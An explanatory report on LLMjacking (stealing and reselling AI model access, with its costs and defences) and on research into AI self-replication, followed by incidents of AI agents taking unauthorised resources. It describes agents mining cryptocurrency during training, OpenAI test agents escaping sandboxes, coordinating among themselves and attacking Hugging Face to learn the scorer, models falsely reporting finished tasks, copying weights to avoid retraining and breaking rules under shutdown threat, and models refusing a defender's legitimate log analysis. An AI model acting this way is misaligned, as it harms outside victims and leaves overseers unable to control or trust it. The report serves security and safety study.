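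A hijacked machine earns little per hour, so cryptojackers do best when their mining program runs unnoticed for a long time. Stealing access to AI models, known as LLMjacking, can cost the victim far more in a single day. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) predicts that criminals will come to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking because it pays so well, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

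### From a leaked key to someone else's bill

LLMjacking usually has four steps:

1. The criminal finds a way in. This is often an API key, a string of characters that tells the provider which account to charge. It can also be a cloud login, or a company's own model server that answers anyone on the internet.
2. A program tests the access to see which models it opens, how much it allows, and whether the account keeps a record of questions and answers.
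3. The criminal uses the access or sells it. Sellers often pool many keys behind a relay server, which forwards each buyer's request with one of the stolen keys. The buyers never see the keys.
4. The provider charges the victim. A victim that runs its own server pays in electricity and lost capacity instead.

Many keys leak through public code. A programmer may upload a project with a key still in it, and deleting the key from the file later doesn't help because older versions stay online. Criminals also trick people into handing over access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that set up a fake page for joining a club of AI users. The page sent people to the real AI provider's website and asked them to paste back a block of text. The text contained a token showing that they had already logged in, so the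 group needed neither a password nor a second login step.

*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes an experiment by Stony Brook University researchers that measured how quickly criminals find leaked keys. The researchers put working keys in 300 unadvertised decoy software packages on eight public sites. A bot tested one of the Amazon keys 7.86 seconds after it appeared. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then someone spent the balance in less than a day. The researchers think criminals had checked the OpenAI keys and kept them until they found a buyer. That is plausible, but the decoys couldn't show what happened during those weeks.

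### The first documented case

Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, coined the term LLMjacking when it published the first documented case on 6 May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reports that the attackers broke into a system running a flawed version of Laravel, a tool for building websites, and took cloud credentials from it. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud.

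The attackers' program could check credentials for ten AI services. It sent requests that contained a deliberate mistake and used the error message to determine whether the account could use a model, without running the model. Brucato also found signs of relay software, which suggested that the attackers planned to sell access.

Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Claude 2 then cost $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, averaging the prices of input and output. Amazon's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato assumed that the attacker would use all of it in four regions, which are separate groups of data centres:

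500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

That estimate was a worst case, and no victim is known to have been billed that much. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published that September, raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. By then, attackers were also trying to enable models that their victims had never used. The attackers' customers included people banned by AI companies and buyers in sanctioned countries.

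### The resale market

Selling stolen access has since become an organised business. From December 2025 to January 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran decoys that looked like badly secured AI servers. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a supply chain with three parts:

- Bots search the internet for AI servers that don't require a login.
- Other machines test these servers, on average two to eight hours later, to see which models they run and how good the answers are.
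- A website sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. It advertises on the messaging services Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

Cohen and Fogel traced the website to someone using the alias "Hecker", whose greeting appeared on its administration page. They also linked the testing machines to the website, but the connection to the bots is weaker because it is based on timing. The sellers may run the bots themselves or just read the results of public scans.

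Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but this figure doesn't measure the size of Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The sessions came from several groups over 40 days, according to a longer version of Cohen and Fogel's report. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other programs. That campaign seemed to be looking for a way into companies' internal systems. Decoys also can't show how many real victims or customers the website had.

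Google found a similar division of labour when its security business Mandiant investigated break-ins during 2026. Some criminals specialise in stealing access, while others run the relay services that resell it, which Google calls "LLM mixers". *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one such service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and ran up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim. Paying that bill would take the revenue from more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions. The service's customers put up with outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys.

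In one of Google's cases, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Google reported charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some companies before they stopped the theft. These figures come from real incidents, so they are stronger evidence than Sysdig's calculations. But companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, and Google sells security services, so the figures indicate how large the charges can get rather than what a typical victim loses.

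### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft has sued to stop one group of resellers. It filed a complaint under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses four people of being at the centre of a network the company calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says that members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. It also accuses the four of developing tools to bypass the services' safeguards. According to Microsoft's complaint, the network's output included intimate images of celebrities made without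 their consent.

The court issued an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website connected to the network. After the seizure, some members blamed each other and others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the US and abroad.

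All of this comes from Microsoft's own account. The lawsuit may have disrupted one network, but it didn't end the trade, since Pillar found a marketplace operating about a year later. Seizing a website is also much easier than collecting damages from defendants in several countries, and other sellers can quickly set up a new site.

### A hijacked account and a rented server

An attacker who controls a whole cloud account can rent servers as well as use models. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an Amazon cloud customer on 28 November 2025. Sysdig made the attack public in February 2026.

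The victim had left credentials for a test user in online storage that anyone could open. The test user wasn't an administrator but could change the code of a small program that had administrator rights. The attacker rewrote this program to create new keys for an administrator, and had those keys eight minutes after stealing the first credentials.

The attacker then used 19 different identities in the account, which made the activity harder to follow. After checking that the account didn't record questions and answers, the attacker ran nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. Next, the attacker tried five times to rent one of Amazon's more powerful AI servers, but Amazon had none available. The attacker then succeeded in renting a less powerful server with eight GPUs.

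The attacker shut this server down after five minutes for unknown reasons. A script left in the victim's storage was set up to train a model, but Brucato and Clark think the attacker may have planned to resell the computing power.

They also believe the attacker used a language model throughout. The attacker wrote detailed code very quickly, tried to get into accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012, and referred to a nonexistent collection of Anthropic training scripts. Language models often invent details like these. The speed alone would be weaker evidence, because a skilled attacker could have prepared scripts in advance.

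### What a day of stolen computing costs

Brucato and Clark give the price of the eight-GPU server as $32.77 an hour, so the attacker's five minutes cost about $2.73. If nobody had stopped the server, the charge would have been:

$32.77 × 24 hours = $786 a day, or about $23,600 in 30 days

Ten such servers running over a weekend, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, would cost the victim about $20,600. Cloud prices vary by region and change over time, so the bill today could be higher or lower.

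Someone with stolen weights could run the model on such servers without buying any chips. Each server has 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the published version of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least five. Those five would cost the victim more than $3,900 a day.

Google reported single-day charges of $100,000, enough to rent about 127 of these servers for a full day. The five failed attempts suggest that an attacker would struggle to rent that many at short notice. An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't have to find available servers, because the provider already has the model running for its customers. The attacker is limited mainly by the account's quota and how long the key keeps working.

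### Stolen computing as the engine of an attack

Criminals can also use stolen model access to attack someone else. Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that on 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw a hacking tool use an exposed server as its source of AI. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on an organisation's own machines. Ollama doesn't require a login by default.

The tool broke an attack into stages, such as identifying the target's software, finding known flaws in it, writing code to exploit them and searching for passwords. At each stage it sent instructions to the model and used the reply to choose the next action. Because the full instructions went to the server every time, Sysdig could reconstruct how the tool worked. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, during which the developer added stages and rewrote others. The tool returned two days later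 with all the additions.

Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network, and most were practice applications that the developer had apparently built. Clark says the developer may have had a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was still illegal. The developer was building an attack tool with stolen computing, but Sysdig's findings don't show an attack on a real victim.

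It is also unclear which model the tool used. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, says it was a version of Llama with its safeguards removed. Clark lists that model as only one of at least seven that the tool requested by name. Three of the others were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer, so a request for a model isn't proof that the server had it.

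Researchers have found about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. This count does not measure how many of the servers criminals have used or how powerful the machines are. Many could be small computers of little use for running a large model.

By autumn, criminals were using stolen AI access to find more to steal. Amazon set up decoy AI servers and watched criminals' AI agents use them between 3 October and 5 November, according to Heaton. In the largest campaign, the agents stole AI keys and used them to access the models they ran on, so the criminals could test more keys without paying more for AI.

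### Why the theft is hard to see

LLMjacking traffic resembles normal use, with short questions going in and text coming out, whereas copying weights requires moving an unusually large file out of a protected system. The stolen key is valid, so the provider has no obvious reason to refuse the request. A relay service also mixes requests from many buyers, much as the resellers behind the distillation campaigns mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

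Victims often have little evidence to examine. Brucato explains that Amazon's standard activity log records each use of a model but not the question or the answer, which customers must turn on a separate log to keep. In both of the Sysdig cases that involved Amazon accounts, the attackers checked this setting first. The relay software that Brucato found evidence of has a policy against using Amazon keys from accounts with that log turned on. Turning it on may therefore deter some thieves as well as help investigators, but it also creates a store of sensitive conversations that the company must protect.

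A sudden rise in use isn't always suspicious either. A company's legitimate bill may multiply within a week when its programmers start using AI agents. But in several of Google's cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services that the attacker used, so any use of them was a clear warning to anyone who was looking.

Self-hosted servers are even harder to monitor, because they have no API bill or provider quota that would reveal unusual use. The owner might notice that the machine is busier than usual, but not that someone in another country is using it to write attack code. An owner who doesn't know that the server is open to the internet probably isn't checking its logs.

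### What limits the damage

Long-lasting keys are the easiest to resell, so the first defence is to use credentials that expire quickly. Amazon can issue temporary credentials to programs, and Brucato and Clark recommend these over permanent keys. If a credential lasts an hour, someone who finds it in old code cannot use it. Changing permanent keys once a month helps much less because bots can find them in seconds. The agents that Amazon watched placed little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days, which suggests that most of the danger comes earlier.

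Temporary credentials don't stop an attacker who uses them at once. The November intruder needed only eight minutes to create new administrator keys, which would have kept working after the first credentials expired. A company therefore has to limit what each credential can do. In the Stony Brook experiment, thieves drained AI keys with unrestricted permissions but no restricted ones. This is encouraging, but the thieves had plenty of unrestricted keys to choose from and might make more effort with restricted ones if those were all they could find.

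Quotas limit how much an account can use in a given time, and region locks prevent it from using data centres that the company doesn't need. Brucato's 2024 calculation shows how much difference they can make:

| Limits on the account | Most an attacker could spend in a day |
|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions | $46,080 |
| 500,000 tokens a minute in one region | $11,520 |
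| 50,000 tokens a minute in one region | $1,152 |

The company has to set the quota above its own peak usage, which leaves some capacity that a thief can use. An attacker who uses up the quota also locks the company out of its own models. Region locks need careful setup because some cloud services automatically send requests to other regions to handle more traffic. The November intruder used such a feature.

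A spending cap limits the loss even if the company has made mistakes elsewhere. Charges of $100,000 a day come to almost $4,200 an hour, so a daily cap of $500 would stop them after about seven minutes if the provider counts usage without delay. Reaching the cap also cuts off the company's own applications, so a hospital or bank that relies on a model may decide that a large bill is better than an outage and put strict caps only on its test accounts. Heaton recommends prepaid credit where a provider offers it, since a thief can't spend more than the balance.

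Usage alerts are weaker because they only help if someone reads them and acts. An email sent on Friday evening about unusual spending may sit unread until Monday. Morin (2026) argues in *LLMjacking* that security staff as well as accountants should investigate spending spikes. The most useful alerts are for events that should never happen, such as someone turning on a new AI service or creating an account that nobody recognises. One attacker in Google's report disguised an account as an internal billing tool, so staff need to check what a new account does as well as its name.

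A company can also block the models and types of server it doesn't use. If it has several Amazon accounts, it can set these rules from a central account, and they apply even to administrators of the other accounts. The account hijacked in November was one of several belonging to the same organisation. A central rule against large AI servers would have stopped the intruder from renting one, even with administrator rights, as long as the central account stayed secure.

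These cloud settings don't protect a server that a company runs itself. The company needs to put a login in front of the model and keep the server off the public internet. Know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who is renting its computing power, don't solve the problem either, because the account a thief uses belongs to a real customer who may already have passed them.

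## Tests of whether an AI can copy itself

Criminals who hijack a cloud account can use it to run almost any AI model they can obtain, and an AI agent that got into the same account could run a copy of itself there. Researchers call it autonomous replication when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. A complete copy consists of the model's weights, the software that runs them, and the agent program, which connects the model to tools and keeps it working towards a goal. If only the agent program is copied to the new machine, the copy still depends on a model running elsewhere.

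*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a system's capability to copy itself and its propensity to try. In most tests, researchers measure capability by telling a model to copy itself and seeing how far it gets.

### The four parts of replication

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, divides replication into four parts:

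| Part | What the agent has to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or compute for its copies | Open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled system | Move a model's weights past security measures of various strengths |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on new machines | Install a copy that can install the next one |
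| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control for long periods | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

The institute used a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a failure to everything that would have to happen first. It split each part into smaller abilities until it had tasks it could test.

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI agents, ran earlier tests in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It gave four simple agents 12 tasks that involved getting resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues note in *SOCK* (2025) that agents of that time could carry out simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to complete long tasks.

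### RepliBench's results in 2025

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. The AI Security Institute puts the total number of tasks at 86 in one place and 65 in another. It tested seven frontier models and charted the results of the best five. It ran the tests in a sealed-off environment and simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

Air and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. It scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds once in 15 attempts gets about 50 percent. That measure is fair for filling in a sign-up form, where a failed attempt does little harm, but too generous for a theft in which the first mistake sets off an alarm.

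Models did best on tasks with clearly defined steps, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the know-your-customer check, which required a convincing fake identity card and a matching photograph. Models also struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

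Some failures had little to do with ability. Models reported finishing tasks they had not started, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

### What a test of the parts can rule out

The institute tested the parts separately because a realistic test of the whole chain is hard to build. Real systems are complex, and an agent that copied itself on the open internet might be difficult to stop. Separate tests also show which step limits the models.

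The argument for testing the parts of replication separately is that an agent that fails at any necessary part can't replicate. A developer can use such a failure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But success on the separate tests doesn't show that an agent can replicate. An agent with an independent 50 percent chance at each of the four parts would complete all of them only about 6 percent of the time.

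An agent that fails one step of a test may still be able to replicate if it can get around that step. An agent that breaks into servers or uses a stolen cloud account doesn't face an identity check, and an open-weight model can download its weights from a public website instead of having to steal them. An open-weight model that got its computing power in one of these ways could avoid two of the obstacles that stopped the 2025 models, but it would still have to keep its copies running.

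### Later scores and the developers' own reports

The 2025 scores are out of date. In a December 2025 report cited by Air and colleagues, the institute found that success on its replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since come out and broken into the institute's hardest simulated network, so 60 percent is probably too low for today's best models.

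Meanwhile, the leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally counted it among the abilities that would trigger its ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced replication to a "checkpoint", which didn't by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so replication test results no longer determine whether a model can be released.

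Developers therefore have less reason to give a replication score in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the model found and exploited real flaws and escaped a test environment. These abilities are relevant to replication, but Air and colleagues point out that the model didn't transfer any weights. Experiments designed to test replication provided more direct evidence in 2026.

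### Copying to a machine the researchers provide

The simplest experiments give an agent a second machine, or a second space on the same machine, and tell it to copy itself there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran this test at Fudan University in Shanghai with two open-weight models, which succeeded in more than half of the trials. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they concluded that AI had crossed a "red line", a limit that many experts had said it must not pass.

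In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, and that more capable models generally did better. Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a single server, succeeded 70 percent of the time.

These experiments covered only one of the four parts, and in an easy form. The models had permission to use the machine, and anyone could already download their weights. A short conventional program can copy files and start a server too. But the Fudan group did show that a model can work out the steps by itself and deal with errors along the way, which a fixed program can't do.

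SOCK tested even less of the process. Its five tasks required an agent to copy its own program, start another process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a restart, and copy the program to a neighbouring container (a separate compartment for running software). Raizada and colleagues tried eight models, which passed 26 of the 40 tests. The hardest tasks reached only level 2 on scales from 0 to 5 for copying and persistence.

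Each container had about 1 gigabyte of disk space by default, far too little for the weights of the tested models, so the agents were copying a program that called a model, without the model itself. The overall scores are also misleading because they weight speed and economy so heavily that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five and came last.

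### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research published a much harder test, in which the agent had to break into the second machine before copying anything to it. The agent received a single instruction and the address of a server running a deliberately flawed website. It had to find the flaw, obtain login details, take control of the server and install a model. The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered questions.

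The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy theirs, because they ran on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure the hacking and installation skills a model would need to copy itself.

| Model | What it installed | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
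| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

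Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their headline figures, which makes sense for measuring ability. Counting them as failures cuts GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half. But refusals offer limited protection, because they varied with how the researchers described the task, and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

Claude improved mainly at the copying stage. Opus 4 found the model files in 35 of 36 runs but moved them to the target in only 8. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 did both in 35 of 36 runs.

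The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada and gave it one instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three break-ins used different flaws, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up each machine so that the agent would find the next target at a known address. They report one such chain, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen.

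### Spreading through a whole network

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. They released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, all with common, real-world weaknesses.

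In 15 seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm gained high-level control of an average of 23.1 machines (70 percent) and copied itself to 20.4 (62 percent). The researchers also say it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is the share of the 31.3 weaknesses it had identified. The worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. An owner who takes a few weeks to install a security update might therefore be too late.

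The worm put the full model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Copies on other machines sent their questions to one of these GPU machines. A defender who found and disconnected all the captured GPU machines would leave the remaining copies without a model to direct them. That could be difficult in a large network, but easier than cleaning every device.

The researchers had designed the worm to spread and built an elaborate agent program to make up for the small model's gaps in knowledge. They left out features that would have helped the worm hide and withheld details that could help criminals build one. The experiment is good evidence of what people could make with a model that runs on one GPU, but much weaker evidence of what such a model would do if someone gave it ordinary work.

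*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with much cheaper hardware, such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes trials on a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

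The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. That is a fair description of the network test, since the model in charge never moved to the devices it took over.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. The Dispute Index notes that they call the timing a rough estimate. Slow output would still be a problem. A 26-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman ran across 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes, and a break-in can require many such answers.

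### How much harder the real internet would be

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that each of their targets had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and that the website stored login details where real websites rarely do.

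The size of the files could also make an agent easier to detect. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a security expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that copying a model as powerful as Claude Mythos this way wasn't currently feasible. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move large files all the time, and that copying took only 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, including thieves quietly reading email, who are harder to notice than an agent that transfers 119 gigabytes and then keeps a GPU busy.

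Air and colleagues think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that an agent can reach, break into and use to run a model. Their test skipped this step. The 175,000 exposed Ollama servers probably include some candidates, though many may be too small.

Simulated services can be easier to get past than real ones. A simulated cloud company may check a text message but not whether a payment card is stolen or whether the same person has opened 50 accounts that day. Simulated people may also give away money more readily than real ones. Tests can also be harder than the real world, because they usually give the agent one target, while an agent on the internet could try thousands and would only need to get past the weakest. The know-your-customer result is probably out of date, because better image generators came out after the AI Security Institute's tests, and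 the institute expected them to improve scores substantially.

The objections apply most strongly to the best closed models, whose weights are much larger and better guarded. None of the 2026 experiments required a model to get its own weights past a developer's upload limits and monitoring. A small open-weight model doesn't face that obstacle and would mostly need to find poorly defended GPUs and keep access to them.

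### Copying that nobody asked for

In all the experiments so far, someone told the agent to copy itself or built it to spread. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave their agents no such instruction in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of machines with software that makes it easy to start more copies of a program. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 21 versions. They ran each version ten times in each of two scenarios.

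In the first scenario, the service had too many requests and the agent had to get it working properly again. Starting more copies is a normal way to do this, so the researchers looked for agents that started more than the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B did so in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both always solved the problem. Of the 21 versions, 14 started too many copies at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their trials.

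In the second scenario, an automatic process was gradually shutting the service down, and the agent had to keep it available. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in nine of ten trials. Zhang and colleagues describe a move to a new, separate installation as an "escape" from termination, but they also count it as completing the task, so an agent that did this may just have been following its instructions. For closed models, the copies contained only the agent program, while the model stayed on its developer's servers.

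The paper concludes that more than half of the agents have a strong tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The results fit the more modest conclusion that many agents use far more computing resources than they need when nobody sets a limit.

In a variation of the first scenario, the researchers told agents not to use any of the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the order to fix the overload. With this rule, the number of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini made copies fell from nine of ten to two. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, the number rose to three. A difference of one trial could easily be chance, though the researchers see a concerning tendency to ignore rules under threat. Their figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether but Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule in every trial, although they write that the Claude models all stopped.

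Other researchers have given a model a reason to copy itself. In a 2024 study described by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control group. Because the researchers created the motive, these rates don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they show that a model can attempt it without a direct order.

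By contrast, the AI Security Institute reported that no model spontaneously tried to replicate itself in the institute's own evaluations up to the end of 2025. Some models in RepliBench had refused to continue once they noticed they were in a simulation. A model that recognises a test may also be less likely to try anything forbidden, so the lack of attempts in the institute's evaluations is weaker evidence of how models behave in real use.

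## Cases of AI systems taking access or computing they were not given

The replication tests ran on machines researchers had set aside for them. But since late 2025, AI developers have reported several cases in which a model took access or computing power that nobody had given it, sometimes from outsiders. These thefts differ from criminals' hijacking of cloud accounts in that no person directed them. None of the published reports describes a model copying its own or another model's weights.

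### Chips diverted to cryptocurrency mining

In the paper *Let It Flow* (2025), a team at Alibaba describes how it built ROME, a model for agents that write code and use tools. During reinforcement learning, the agent practised tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could run programs.

The agent used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In one case it also opened a connection to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training logs and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

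The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, though the paper doesn't say by how much. The team then searched its logs for unsafe behaviour, sorted what it found into categories and built data for testing agents and training them to behave more safely.

None of the tasks included or required mining, so the mining is hard to explain as a means to an assigned goal. The paper calls such actions "instrumental side effects" of training but doesn't identify a goal they served or say where the coins went. It gives too little detail to tell whether the agent was gathering resources or imitating attack scripts without any use for the money.

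### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

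The agents found ways to send each other messages and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

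In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in, and the company cut off the agents on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later without knowing whose agents they were, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had already missed several warnings:

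| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how important this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service that they had taken control of | Took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
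| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had such monitors on much of its other work at the time, but not on these tests. It has since improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they might do worse against a different kind of attack.

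### Commercial models refuse to help

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial language models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised others to have such a model ready before an attack, but said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

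### The damage and the repairs

Hugging Face announced in July that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. OpenAI reported in August that agents had also copied some private data into public datasets and altered a private code repository, although the change never went live. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

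Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

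### What the agents were after

OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Reading the research paper on ExploitGym had also led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag.

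OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

The tasks help explain why the agents kept going. The test included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

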